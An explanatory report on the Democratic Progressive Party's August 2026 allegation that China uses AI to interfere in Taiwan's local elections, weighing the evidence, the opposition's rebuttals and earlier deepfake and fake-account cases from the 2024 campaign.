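# The DPP's allegation that Beijing uses AI to interfere in Taiwan's 2026 elections

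## What does a newcomer need to know about Taiwan's elections and China's part in them?

On 16 August 2026 the China Affairs Department of Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) warned that artificial intelligence was strengthening Beijing's interference in the island's elections. It told voters to watch for messages tailored to them, accounts posing as Taiwanese people, and faked recordings released just before the vote. The warning concerned the local elections of 28 November 2026, in which voters chose mayors, county magistrates, councillors and other local officials.

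The department is the DPP's office for relations with China, not a government agency, so the warning came from a party competing in the election. Beijing has repeatedly denied interfering in Taiwan's votes. It accuses the DPP of promoting separatism and of using tension with China for political ends, as Radio Free Asia reported in *Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow* (2026).

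### The island and its two main parties

Taiwan has 23 million people and its own elected president, legislature and armed forces. Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The division goes back to 1949, when the Kuomintang (KMT), then China's ruling party, lost a civil war to the Communists and withdrew to Taiwan with its government. Taiwan's government today rejects Beijing's claim and says that only the island's people can decide its future.

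The KMT is now the largest opposition party. The DPP has held the presidency since 2016, first under Tsai Ing-wen and since 2024 under Lai Ching-te. Taiwanese often call the DPP's side of politics "green" and the KMT's side "blue".

The DPP and the KMT differ most sharply over China. The DPP wants closer relations with countries such as the United States and Japan, while the KMT wants more engagement with Beijing and rejects the label "pro-China". In April 2026 the KMT's leader, Cheng Li-wun, met Xi Jinping in Beijing. According to Reuters' *Chinese state media amplify Taiwan opposition voices to undermine DPP government* (2026), Xi told her that their two parties must "consolidate political mutual trust" and work towards reunification. The KMT told Reuters that the trip continued a long tradition of top-level meetings, and that the two parties have many differences but both believe in settling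 them through dialogue.

Beijing would fairly clearly rather deal with the KMT than the DPP, but that preference doesn't show that it is running a covert campaign against the DPP. Even if it were, the campaign would not by itself implicate the KMT, which said in February 2026 that it opposed interference in the local elections by external actors.

### What the local elections decide

Every four years, Taiwanese voters fill nine kinds of local post on a single day, in what are known locally as the "nine-in-one" elections. They elect the mayors of six large municipalities, the mayors and magistrates of 16 smaller cities and counties, and the councils of all these places. They also elect township heads and councillors, the chiefs and councillors of indigenous districts, and the chiefs of villages and urban boroughs.

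Parties and newspapers judge the results by how many of the 22 mayor and magistrate posts each party wins. In 2022 the KMT won 14 and the DPP five, while a smaller party and independents won the other three. The vote was closer, at roughly 50% for the KMT to 42% for the DPP. It was the DPP's second heavy defeat in a row, after it fell from 13 posts in 2014 to six in 2018.

Local matters usually decide these contests. *Why Taiwan’s 2026 Local Elections Will be Key to PRC Cognitive Warfare* (2026), from the Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, lists housing, food security and patronage (favours that local politicians give in return for support). In 2022 the DPP tried to make the vote about national security and resistance to Beijing. It suffered its worst local result in years, and Tsai, then president, resigned as party chair. *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local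 elections* (Wu, 2026) reports that discussion in 2026 was again about welfare benefits and the cost of living. Even Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate in Taipei, who was known for organising civil defence courses and whom Beijing had sanctioned, gained ground by promising more trees and a more responsive city government.

The Global Taiwan Institute argues that this insulation is weakening because, as Taiwanese politics has polarised, local factions have lost power and voters rely more on party loyalty. That may be right, but the 2022 elections are a reminder that even loyal party voters can be unmoved by a campaign about Beijing.

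One reason Beijing might care who runs a county is the presidential election of January 2028. Local office gives politicians a platform from which to seek national office, and local results can strengthen or bring down a party leader. Chen Shihmin, a political scientist at National Taiwan University, told Wu that the 2026 result, in which the DPP claimed 10 of the 22 posts, would allow the party to unite behind Lai for a second term. Tsai, by contrast, resigned as party chair after the DPP's losses in 2022. But local and presidential results are only loosely linked. The DPP lost badly in the local elections of 2018 and 2022, and each time it won the presidency about fourteen months later.

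China also has reasons to care about local elections that have nothing to do with 2028. Mayors and magistrates can favour closer economic ties with China in their own areas. *Taiwan Local Elections Are Where China's Disinformation Strategies Begin*, an essay the Council on Foreign Relations published during the 2022 campaign, argues that China develops its disinformation methods in local elections rather than national ones. Some analysts add that local elections suit covert work because the information space is so fragmented that operators are less likely to be detected. This is plausible, but if local operations are harder to spot, finding few of them is weaker evidence that few took place.

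The DPP had a motive to warn of foreign meddling because it expected a hard election, though the meddling may also be real. William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Radio Free Asia in August that the KMT was on course to win more counties, but that the DPP could mount a serious challenge in several races. He also thought Taiwan had "legitimate reason to worry" about Chinese interference that uses AI.

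### Where Taiwanese people meet politics online

Only 25% of people surveyed in Taiwan in 2026 said they trusted news overall, according to *Taiwan* (2026), a country profile from the Reuters Institute, Oxford's centre for the study of journalism. That is five points lower than a year earlier and well below the international average of 37%. About 42% get news through social media.

People in Taiwan use each platform differently. Politicians post formal statements and policies on Facebook, where a user's audience tends to include relatives, colleagues and the boss. People also share political material on LINE, the messaging app that families and workplaces use for group chats, but these chats are private, so outside researchers cannot easily count it. For video, people use YouTube and TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company. *Short Videos and Influencer Impact* (2025), published by TWNIC,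 the body that manages Taiwan's internet addresses, reports a survey of 2,142 people in the summer of 2025. It found that 78% had watched short videos in the previous three months and 58% watched them every day. When people who follow online influencers were asked how often they watched them on politics and current events, the most common answer was "rarely" (41%), so the audience for political video is smaller than the audience for short video as a whole.

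Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched the text-based network Threads in July 2023. Taiwan generates 21% of Threads traffic worldwide, by one industry estimate, although the network is a secondary service in most countries.

Threads became popular in Taiwan partly because it had no rival to displace. At most 1% to 5% of Taiwanese people used Twitter regularly, the political scientist Austin Wang told MIT Technology Review for *Why Threads is suddenly popular in Taiwan* (2024). Most early users left Threads within months, in Taiwan as elsewhere. Wang dates its revival to November 2023, two months before a presidential election, when anxious DPP supporters noticed that their political complaints reached more readers there than on Facebook or Instagram. They gathered there and began to mobilise. By the spring of 2024, he said, the two main groups of users were pro-DPP (green) voters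 and school students. Taiwan's voting age is 20, so most of those students were too young to vote at the time, but the oldest had reached it by November 2026.

Threads' design helped as well. Ketagalan Media's *The Digital Night Market* (2026), an essay rather than a survey, points out that the algorithm favours posts from strangers over posts from people the user knows, and that users can post without their whole social circle seeing it. Users complain about dates and customers, return lost wallets, and ask how to cook unfamiliar vegetables. When Typhoon Danas struck in July 2025, they put together a live map of floods and blocked roads. Politicians have adapted to the platform too, with Tsai posting pictures of her dogs.

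Those same features help anyone who wants to pose as an ordinary Taiwanese user. A new account with no friends can still reach a large audience, and nobody expects it to show a face or a history. According to Ketagalan Media, users mock posts that look too polished and treat typos and raw emotion as proof of a real person. That test worked fairly well against clumsy bots but works poorly against a language model, which can produce slang and spelling mistakes on request.

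Still, only 30% of people use Threads and 14% use it for news, according to the Reuters Institute. Researchers studying covert accounts will probably focus on Threads more than its share of voters justifies, partly because its posts are public and therefore easy to study.

### Chinese influence before generative AI

The campaign against Taiwan was under way before generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) became a concern. In 2020 Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group that tracks Chinese influence, divided the campaign into four parts, according to the Taipei Times: China's foreign propaganda machine; young "cybernationalists" (Chinese internet users motivated by patriotism); content farms (websites that mass-produce low-quality, sensational articles), which supplied conspiracy theories; and Taiwanese collaborators who spread disinformation, mostly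 for money.

Puma Shen, the lab's head, considered the content farms and the collaborators the most dangerous. He said the collaborators included internet celebrities and borough wardens, who hold one of the nine types of post filled in local elections. They planted small, well-made false stories in particular communities, where the stories spread by word of mouth. He also said that people who called themselves neutral were the easiest to influence, because committed partisans ignored whatever contradicted their side. Shen's account is well informed, but he ran for mayor of Taipei for the DPP six years later and is now a party to the dispute.

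State media were China's most visible tool for influencing Taiwan before its January 2024 elections. *Targeting Taiwan* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, examines the Chinese state outlets that targeted the island. It also describes radio propaganda from China and a gap in Taiwan's defences, where the media regulator has authority over radio and television but not over social media. In 2022 the regulator withdrew a proposal to regulate online platforms after a public backlash.

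Beijing also applied pressure openly. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026) describes a decade of growing "gray zone" tactics, which stop short of armed attack. These were diplomatic and economic measures, and ships and aircraft sent across the lines that mark off Taiwan's sea and airspace. As an example, the DPP said in its August statement that Beijing combined military intimidation, economic coercion, cyberattacks and disinformation after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in 2022. 台灣好新聞 carried the text in *中共把2026九合一選舉列為對台工作關鍵！ 民進黨曝AI介選「精準投放、身分偽裝」新招* (2026).

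Beijing can also apply economic pressure by offering rewards, which suit local elections fairly well. It can buy a county's farm produce, ease its import restrictions or send tour groups, and academics in Taiwan expected such offers in 2026.

China's covert interference changed around the 2022 local elections. The Global Taiwan Institute reports that Doublethink Lab found fewer content farms and a more scattered effort that was harder to trace. Operators had shifted from promoting China to amplifying existing disputes among Taiwanese people. Fake accounts from China heavily circulated a rumour that the DPP planned to sell TSMC, the chipmaker on which much of Taiwan's economy depends, to the United States. Media directed by the Chinese Communist Party amplified divisive topics during the campaign, as did Taiwanese outlets that shared their outlook but had no relationship with the party.

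A crude article praising Beijing more or less gives away its origin, but a complaint about the DPP that thousands of Taiwanese voters also make is much harder to trace. Investigators have to check when the accounts spreading it were created, what those accounts post in common, and where their operators are located.

### Four terms

Reports about Chinese interference lean on a few words that sound more exact than they often are.

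- An *influence operation* is an organised effort to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. Warplanes near the island are pressure, but nobody hides them, so they fall outside the term. A suspected case is the group of nearly 2,700 Threads accounts that Taiwanese officials reported to Meta shortly before the 2026 vote, described in AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026).
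- A *fake persona* is an account that presents an invented person, whether people run it, or software, or both. NewsGuard, an American company that tracks false information, found 294 Threads accounts showing attractive women who supposedly wanted to marry Taiwanese men, as Lin (2026) reported in *Chinese Network Launches Hundreds of Fake Dating Accounts*.
- A *deepfake* is video, image or audio that someone has made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The DPP's example from the 2024 presidential campaign was a recording of Terry Gou, a businessman who had hoped to run for president. Radio Free Asia calls it a "suspected" fake, and suspicion is often as far as anyone gets with a sound clip. A genuine video with a false caption may mislead just as many people, but it is not a deepfake.
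- *Attribution* is the work of establishing who runs an operation, and with what confidence. It goes in steps. An investigator may show that the same hands control a set of accounts, then that those hands are in China, and then that the Chinese state paid or directed them. Evidence for one step does not carry over to the next. When CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) relayed findings from Doublethink Lab after the vote, the phrase "suspected China-linked" covered a probable tie to the country and left open who had given the orders.

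## What exactly did the DPP allege, on what basis, and who disputes it?

The China Affairs Department published its warning on Facebook on 16 August, about three and a half months before the vote. The department claimed that China's leaders had made Taiwan's local elections a priority, and it listed three ways in which AI was "upgrading" Chinese interference. The claim and the list have separate sources, and proving one would not prove the other.

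### What the department wrote

The first item on the department's list was "precision delivery", according to the text in 台灣好新聞. An operator collects people's personal data and traces of their online activity, works out what different voters care about, and writes political messages to suit their age, occupation, region or political leaning. Parties in most democracies target their advertising in similar ways. What would be new is a foreign government having good enough data on Taiwanese voters and using AI to write many versions with little effort. The department did not specify what data Beijing had.

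The next tactic the DPP alleged was "identity disguise", in which operators use AI to imitate the vocabulary, tone and local concerns of Taiwanese people and to run fake accounts and invented characters. These join clubs, chat groups and online communities, where a message from abroad can pass for a neighbour's opinion.

The last method the department described was the "final raid", in which a faked recording, video, endorsement or scandal appears a few days, or even a few hours, before people vote. A fake released that late does not have to be very good, because the candidate has little time to deny it and fact-checkers have little time to examine it. The department warned that this "golden time" for clarification would be too short.

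A campaign could use any of these three methods without the others, so evidence of one does not establish the other two. For example, fake accounts can operate without voter data, and real people can spread a forged recording without help from fake accounts.

The department also described a division of labour, which it called an "interference industry chain". In its account, some people collect public opinion, voter data and trending topics in Taiwan. Local collaborators, social media accounts and content platforms then distribute the messages. Analysts measure how far each message spreads and what feelings it stirs, and the operators use the results to learn by trial and error what persuades people, much as a commercial marketing agency does. The department named no company, agency or person at any stage of the chain.

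The DPP summed up its advice to voters as "three don'ts and one check". It told them not to rush to believe material that is of unknown origin, that deliberately stirs up emotion, or whose original they cannot find. The check is to look for the original source and compare it with reports from credible media and fact-checkers.

The department asked the government, which the DPP runs, for better forensic analysis of deepfakes, labels on AI content and ways to trace its origin. It also asked for closer cooperation between ministries, more secure election systems and better protection of personal data. It put the most emphasis on publishing corrections faster once a fake is spotted.

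### Fact, inference and forecast

The post moves between things that had happened, things the department concluded from them, and things it feared would happen.

| What the department wrote | Kind of statement | Basis it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing treats the local elections as a key test of its work on Taiwan | Report at second hand | Unnamed "media reports" |
| AI-made videos and a suspected fake recording circulated in 2024 | Reported fact | Cases from the presidential campaign |
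| Interference is riskier in 2026 than it was in 2024 | Inference | AI has improved since then |
| An "industry chain" for interference is forming | Inference | None |
| Voters may meet tailored messages, fake Taiwanese accounts and last-minute fakes | Forecast | No case from 2026 |

All the AI examples in the post date from the 2024 presidential campaign. For 2026, the department argued that the risk would "inevitably" rise because the tools had matured. This is a reasonable argument about what Beijing could do, but a weaker one about what it was doing in August 2026, because a government that can forge a candidate's voice may still decide that economic inducements, such as buying a county's pineapples, work better.

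The post's grammar makes its forecast easy to mistake for a report. Under a heading that told readers to be on guard this year, the department described the three methods in plain statements, with hardly a "may" or a "could". Chinese verbs have no tense, so a translator has to choose one, and the English present tense makes the warning read as a description of current events.

Taiwanese outlets reported the same post differently on the same day. The department wrote that the industry chain "is forming". *AI假冒台灣網友帶風向 民進黨點名中國介選3大手法再升級* (簡, 2026) says the chain "may" gradually have formed and describes the three methods as risks that could appear this year. The summary at the top of *AI讓中共介選手段升級！民進黨中國部示警：謹記「三不一查」原則* (三立新聞網, 2026) says without qualification that the chain is already in place.

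The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that gathers news reports about harm from AI. Its summary *AI-Driven Election Interference Targets Taiwan's 2026 Elections* drops the qualifications and opens by stating that Chinese actors "are using advanced AI systems" to interfere. Software wrote the summary and classed the case as an "incident" on the ground that the harm was "realized and ongoing, not merely potential".

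Judging by the department's own post, that label is wrong, because the post describes no harm from 2026, only the party's expectation of it. The OECD marks the summary as AI-generated and tells readers not to report it as the organisation's official view. That is fair warning to anyone who reads the page, but a researcher who counts the monitor's entries will still count this forecast as an event.

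### The report from Beidaihe

The department attributed its claim about Beijing's priorities to media reports about Beidaihe, a seaside resort east of Beijing where senior Communist Party figures spend part of the summer. Those reports began on 10 August, when 三立新聞網's *北戴河密令／四層面亂台灣！中共視2026地方選舉為成敗關鍵 官員揭內幕* (2026) relayed unnamed Taiwanese security officials' interpretation of the retreat. The headline used the phrase "secret order", but the article presented the officials' "observation and analysis".

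The officials attributed four lines of policy to Beijing, which 三立新聞網's *中共北戴河會議下令介選？* (2026) set out the next day:

- oppose Taiwan's military spending and its deployment of drones;
- use legal, psychological, international and military means to cut off Taiwan's international space;
- put every available resource into winning over Taiwanese who oppose independence;
- treat the 2026 local elections as the key to success or failure in work on Taiwan, and give "patriotic forces" there the greatest possible support.

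None of the four involves AI. The department itself linked them to AI, under the slogan "patriotic forces + AI deepfakes". Even if the officials were right about Beijing's priorities, the support could have consisted of tour groups, farm purchases and invitations to China.

President Lai, who chairs the DPP, repeated the claim on 12 August at a party meeting in the southern city of Kaohsiung. *賴清德高談中共北戴河會議 李彥秀分析對台兩大風險* (黃, 2026) reports that he too cited media reports and described a "very serious" instruction from Beidaihe. Four days later the department cited media reports again. But the security services answer to Lai, so the claim had gone from his officials to the press and back to him and his party without anyone adding a new source. Because several outlets carried it, the claim looks better supported than it is.

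The KMT attacked the claim at once. Hsiao Hsu-tsen, a vice-chair of the party, said on 11 August that the DPP had made the story up to frighten people. He argued that no meeting is officially called the "Beidaihe meeting", and said he did not believe that Taiwanese officials could know so much about what went on there.

The point about the name has some basis but is weak, since "Beidaihe" is common shorthand for whatever leaders discuss at the resort. *幕後／中共定調對台美策略 對內人事「打三不純」、「抓三種人」* (陶, 2026) explains that the party abolished its formal working sessions at Beidaihe under Hu Jintao, and that Xi has held informal gatherings there instead. Such a gathering need not produce a directive that anyone could obtain.

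Hsiao's doubt about access is harder to answer. The retreat was due to last two weeks, and the first reports appeared about halfway through. According to those reports, Xi no longer invites retired leaders, which leaves fewer people who could talk. Taiwan's intelligence services may well have sources close to Xi, but nobody outside the services can check whether they do.

On 13 August, KMT legislator Li Yen-hsiu said that either false information had misled Lai, he was deliberately creating an impression of interference, or he really had the contents of a secret meeting and had endangered Taiwan's agents by announcing them. She did not mention another possibility, that officials had released a general assessment that exposed no agents. The four points are vague enough to fit this explanation, and an analyst could have written most of them from Beijing's public statements. Ko Chih-en, the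 KMT's candidate for mayor of Kaohsiung, told Lai to produce his evidence.

Even within the DPP, politicians disagreed about how much the Beidaihe gathering mattered. The legislator Chung Chia-pin said that Xi had concentrated so much power in himself that it no longer deserved much attention, according to 三立新聞網's *傳中共「北戴河」密令介選！綠：台灣「愛國力量」是愛中華民國* (2026). Chung did not doubt that Beijing wanted to influence the vote. The Mainland Affairs Council, the government body for relations with China, called Chinese interference a well-known fact, according to the headline of 台灣大紀元's *傳中共視九合一選舉為對台「成敗關鍵」 陸委會：介選是眾所周知事實* (2026). The council's judgement concerns China's record and does not confirm what anyone discussed at the resort.

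The claim about priorities is plausible and fits Beijing's reasons for caring about local office, but it is still an assessment by unnamed officials on one side.

### Other warnings in 2026

Other Taiwanese warnings that year included more figures. According to *Taiwan Warns of Chinese Election Meddling via AI Disinfo and Cyber Attacks* (IANS, 2026), the National Security Bureau counted about 13,000 suspicious accounts and 860,000 "disputed messages" in a spring report to the legislature. The bureau said the messages were made with AI and spread by Chinese state media, trolls, suspicious accounts and content farms.

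These figures show that the bureau was recording activity in 2026, not just predicting it. But the messages were mainly about foreign affairs, defence and the economy, which are national subjects that county magistrates don't decide. The figures are also counts of messages and don't measure how many people read them.

The bureau's largest figure was 173.28 million attacks on the government's computer network in the first quarter of 2026, or nearly two million a day. Most were presumably automated. The bureau said the attacks were meant to gather intelligence, conduct surveillance and steal data, and that they could be part of interference in the local elections. Stolen personal data would help someone tailor messages to voters, but the number of attacks doesn't show how much data was stolen.

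For the election itself, the bureau expected deepfakes, false opinion polls, illegal betting rings, paid trips to China and purchases of farm produce from friendly counties. The department's August warning also lists deepfakes, but not false polls or betting.

The department's earlier warning, issued on 28 June, was in one respect better supported than the later one, because it concerned an actual case from 2026. 台灣好新聞's *163個粉專同步散布假警報 民進黨：中國網軍企圖干擾年底選舉* (2026) reports that security experts had found 163 Facebook-style fan pages posting false "national-level alerts" and false notices of school and office closures. The pages published hundreds of posts within a short time, with nearly the same timing and format. People outside Taiwan managed more than 90% of the pages, and some of the managers were in China.

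Citing media reports, the department added that the operation was suspected of ties to a company in China's Hebei province. It said content farms produce material in bulk, foreign-run pages disguise its origin, fake accounts spread it, and AI tools speed up the writing. The result looks like gossip, a leak or a trend in public opinion. This account is close to the "industry chain" of August, and it included at least a suspected company.

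The June case is less clearly connected to an election. A false notice that schools are closed favours no candidate, and the vote was five months away. A network that can publish hundreds of matching posts could later turn to politics, which probably worried the department. "Outside Taiwan" also doesn't necessarily mean "in China", and a company in Hebei is not the Chinese government. The department left the case out of its August post, even though it would have been the only example from 2026.

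The June warning also cited a figure from the security services of more than 2.15 million false messages aimed at Taiwan in 2024. Comparing this with the bureau's 860,000 doesn't show a trend, because the first figure is a total for a whole year and the second comes from a report early in 2026. Officials also called the messages "false" in the first case and "disputed" in the second.

The DPP and unnamed officials continued their warnings through the autumn. On 20 September the department described older methods, saying Beijing had long put resources into villages, temples and the associations of farmers and fishermen, as 台灣大紀元's *中共統戰觸角伸基層 綠：3類親共者搶進選舉* (2026) reported.

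On 13 October an official familiar with China's "united front" work, the Communist Party's effort to win over people outside its ranks, predicted deepfakes, fake accounts and targeted disinformation in the race for mayor of Taipei. webindia123's *China suspected of planning disinformation campaign to influence Taipei mayoral election* (2026) gives the reasoning. In August a court had sentenced Xu Chunying, an immigrant from China, to seven years in prison for offences that included acting on Beijing's direction to influence Taiwanese politics. The Interior Ministry had already dissolved an association for cross-strait families where she had been secretary-general. The official expected Beijing to move online because that route had become harder to use. This is also a forecast, but it rests on a specific change in Beijing's options, which is more than the department offered in August.

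A week later, the claim was that China was already expanding its use of AI to manipulate election information and sway the result. It appeared in ABC Color's *Taiwán denuncia que China está usando IA para “influir” en elecciones locales* (2026), which carried a Spanish agency's account of a report by Taiwan's CNA.

The DPP itself sounded more careful on 27 October. *民進黨：選舉接近「錯假訊息快速擴散」 籲民眾提高警覺* (高, 2026) reported that party spokeswoman Lin Chu-yin warned of AI-made political videos, unverified polls and groups of accounts that liked and commented in concert. But she said the origin of some of the accounts was unclear, and she spoke of manipulation from inside as well as outside Taiwan. By then the party was discussing accounts that people could see, which are harder to attribute to Beijing than hypothetical ones.

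### What Beijing and the KMT replied

Beijing has denied interference and accused the DPP of exploiting tension with China, but only in general terms. Its denials are weak evidence either way, since a government would deny running covert accounts just as firmly whether or not it was running them.

The day after the vote, Zhang Han, a spokeswoman for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, responded to the DPP's gains. 張 (2026), in *民進黨九合一增版圖 國台辦氣嗆堅決打擊「台獨」*, quotes her as saying that most people on the island wanted peace, development, exchange and cooperation, and that no change in its politics could stop unification. She also repeated that Beijing opposed interference by "external forces", a phrase it uses for foreign countries, not itself. The AI allegation did not come up.

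In February the KMT issued a statement against outside interference in response to reports of Chinese preparations for the local elections. In August its politicians dismissed the Beidaihe story. These positions are compatible, because a party can oppose foreign interference in principle and still think that a particular report of it is invented.

Hsiao, Ko and Li made their August remarks between the 11th and the 13th, before the department published its post. They disputed the claim that Beijing had given an order and were not responding to the list of AI methods, so it would be wrong to cite them as denying that China could run fake Taiwanese accounts or release a forged recording.

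### Did the DPP have a motive to exaggerate?

Li's larger complaint was that the DPP was afraid of losing. She pointed to polls showing that the KMT might win Kaohsiung, and argued that such a loss would hurt Lai's authority and even his chances of a second term. Lai's speech to the party meeting gave her argument some support, because he said the DPP had to win Kaohsiung and also brought up the order from Beidaihe.

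The allegation could benefit the DPP. Talk of Beijing's "patriotic forces" casts suspicion on the opposition without naming anyone, and Hsiao thought the story was aimed at his side. A warning of foreign meddling also gives a party a ready explanation if it loses.

Even the advice to voters could have helped the DPP, whether or not the department intended it. A genuine leak often has an unknown source, makes people angry and arrives without the original file. Voters who followed the "three don'ts" in the last days of the campaign would have hesitated to believe a true scandal as well as a false one, and a governing party generally has more to fear from leaks.

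The DPP's motive was real and explains why it spoke up, but it is little help in judging whether the party was right. The DPP had every reason to warn people if Beijing was preparing an AI campaign against it, but a party that expected a hard election might have issued the same warning even if Beijing was preparing nothing. The post is therefore weak evidence for the allegation, and the party's interest in publishing it is weak evidence against. The KMT had its own interest in making voters think the danger was imaginary.

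It is also doubtful that the theme of Chinese interference wins votes. If the DPP were thinking only of its own advantage, it might have chosen to talk about rents instead after its 2022 defeat.

Sze-Fung Lee, an independent researcher who studies Chinese hybrid warfare, also took the danger seriously. She told Radio Free Asia that she expected AI to play a larger part in November, through deepfakes, coordinated fake accounts and more sophisticated targeting of voters. Her list is almost the same as the department's. She based her informed forecast on the repeated use of AI in earlier elections, but she gave no example from 2026 either.

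The party's interest matters more in judging the evidence that came afterwards. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected the DPP to watch closely for disinformation that damaged its prospects and to look for clues linking that disinformation to China. A party that searches this way will find more of the operations that hurt it than of those that hurt its rivals, and it will be quicker to attribute an anonymous account to Beijing when the account attacks a DPP candidate.

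## How was AI used in Taiwan's votes of 2024 and 2025?

The DPP's August post cited two cases from the campaign for the presidential election of 13 January 2024. One was a set of videos promoting "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", an e-book about the outgoing president. The other was the suspected fake recording of Terry Gou. Fact-checkers had also examined an earlier clip, from August 2023, in which the candidate Ko Wen-je seemed to attack Lai Ching-te. In all three cases, the evidence that someone used AI is separate from the evidence that someone in China was responsible.

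### "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen"

The e-book appeared in December 2023 under the pen name Lin Leshu, and nobody has identified the author. It mixed facts with political rumours and accused Tsai of corruption and of gaining power through sex. *From Taipei to Brussels* (Ferenczy and Lau, 2025) reports that people downloaded it more than 27,000 times. Lau works for Doublethink Lab, which investigated the case.

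Videos advertising the book used AI-generated presenters to read out its contents in Cantonese as well as Mandarin. Ferenczy and Lau report more than 20 versions, made with CapCut, an editing app from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, found at least 490 YouTube videos that mentioned the book between 4 and 10 January, after which YouTube suspended the channels. The two figures are compatible, since an operator can upload one version many times. But ASPI's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024) does not specify how many of the 490 used AI.

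There is little doubt that some of the videos used AI-generated presenters. ASPI matched one presenter to a "speaking portrait" that the American company D-ID offers only to paying customers, and another video appeared to come from an app by Mobvoi, a Chinese AI company. The presenters did not imitate real people, so the videos were not deepfakes in the usual sense. AI made the videos cheap to produce in bulk, but their false claims came from an existing book.

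Li (2024) reported in *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, for the non-profit Taiwan FactCheck Center, that fake accounts were the first to share the videos and other fake accounts left identical comments underneath. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau, part of the justice ministry, found that Facebook pages then boosted AI-made videos of this kind. People in Cambodia and Myanmar ran some of the pages. The videos ended up in Taiwanese groups about entertainment, religion and neighbourhood affairs.

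ASPI attributed the promotion to Spamouflage, a large network of fake accounts with links to Chinese law enforcement. Accounts in the same campaign also attacked Lai. ASPI thought their link to Spamouflage "very likely" because they had earlier targeted Chinese dissidents and Japan's release of treated wastewater, which a Taiwanese partisan would have had little reason to do. ASPI also noted that the accounts posted mostly between 9am and 9pm Beijing time, but Taiwan is in the same time zone, so those hours would fit an office there just as well.

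The book's text contained errors typical of converting China's simplified characters into the traditional ones used in Taiwan, and its file data pointed to a word processor that is common only in mainland China. There is strong evidence that a Chinese network promoted the book, and weaker evidence, including these clues, that its author was Chinese too.

### The recording of Terry Gou

Gou, the founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, left the presidential race in November 2023 and never formally endorsed anyone. A few days before the election, a forged letter circulated in which he endorsed one of the remaining candidates, and his campaign disowned it. On election day, YouTube videos appeared with audio of what sounded like Gou endorsing the same candidate.

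Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024) attributes the videos to Storm-1376, the company's name for Spamouflage. It calls the voice "likely AI-generated, as Gou made no such statement". That is a good reason to think the recording was fake, but a human mimic could have made it, and Microsoft gave no forensic result. The attribution to China is therefore firmer than the finding that AI was used, although people usually cite the case as an example of a deepfake.

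This example matches the "final raid" more closely than the DPP's other one, because the operators released the recording when Gou had only hours to answer it. The attempt failed because YouTube acted before many people had heard the recording. Microsoft said it had not previously seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. The company judged that the power of such content to sway audiences "remains low", but said this might change.

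### The recording of Ko Wen-je

On the evening of 16 August 2023, Taiwanese news organisations received an email with a 58-second sound file. The sender claimed it was a recording from an internal meeting of the Taiwan People's Party (TPP), the smaller opposition party that Ko led. In it, a voice like Ko's mocked the trip that Lai, then vice-president, was making to Paraguay with stops in the United States. The voice also said that people had received 800 Taiwan dollars (about US$25) each to turn out for Lai. The TPP immediately denied that Ko had said it and took the matter to the Investigation Bureau.

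Nine days later, the bureau announced that the clip was very probably a deepfake, based on its detection software, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *2024選舉查證筆記第一集* (2023). Prosecutors later sounded more certain, telling the reporter Chien that investigators had run the file through Reality Defender, an American detection service, and found that AI had generated it (*Bureaus to be on disinformation alert*).

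Others could not confirm this. Reality Defender would not say whether the bureau was a customer, and 404 Media, which published *Taiwan Claims Deepfake Audio Is Defaming a Presidential Candidate*, did not know whether the clip was a deepfake. Hung, Fu and colleagues' *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election* reports that experts consulted by a fact-checking organisation could not determine this either. The fact-checkers described the speech as disjointed and incomplete, which could result from a poor voice model or from splicing together real recordings.

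The recording was probably a deepfake, but its origin is unknown, and nobody has publicly traced the email to China. Shortly before the election, prosecutors were still looking for the source and had only "not ruled out" a foreign one. Motive doesn't identify the source either, because the clip made Lai look corrupt and Ko look petty, which would have suited several people in Taiwan as well as Beijing.

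### Other fakes from the presidential campaign

The Taiwan FactCheck Center found more cases as the vote approached. The cases below come from Li's *Seeing is not believing* (2023), Li's follow-up article, and the centre's check of the "immoral Lai" recording.

| What the fake showed | Signs of AI | What investigators learned of its source |
|---|---|---|
| Lai praising a joint KMT–TPP ticket | AI may have made or altered the voice; an editor had also cut a "not" from a real speech | An obscure YouTube account |
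| Xi Jinping advising Taiwanese voters | Deepfake tools had most likely changed his face and lips | An early poster ran an account that mocked Xi |
| Lai calling himself "immoral" and attacking his own party | Experts and detection tools found a synthetic voice | A YouTube channel with 25 subscribers |
| A presenter saying that Lai had mistresses | Unnatural lips and face, blurred background | 101 suspicious Facebook accounts, country unknown |

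The Xi video seems to have begun as a joke mocking him. Other users then added captions saying he supported the KMT and TPP candidates. It was probably not Chinese interference, even though it used AI and featured Xi.

The 101 accounts that spread the story about mistresses look more professional. The Taiwan FactCheck Center reported that all but three had published their first post between mid-September and 1 December 2022, and that 94 showed nothing in public except a profile picture. Somebody had created the accounts in bulk about a year before using them to spread the story. Even so, the centre saw little sign that the AI-made videos it was tracking had much influence.

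Another fake video dubbed an old television interview about Ukraine to make Rob Wittman, a US congressman, appear to support the DPP. Taiwanese officials and civic groups later told reporters in Washington that Chinese actors had distorted the words of at least one member of Congress, according to The Hill's *China’s AI-driven election meddling in Taiwan points to 2024 risks in US*. They may have meant this video. Beijing opposes the DPP, but the aim of the fake endorsement could have been to suggest that Washington was meddling.

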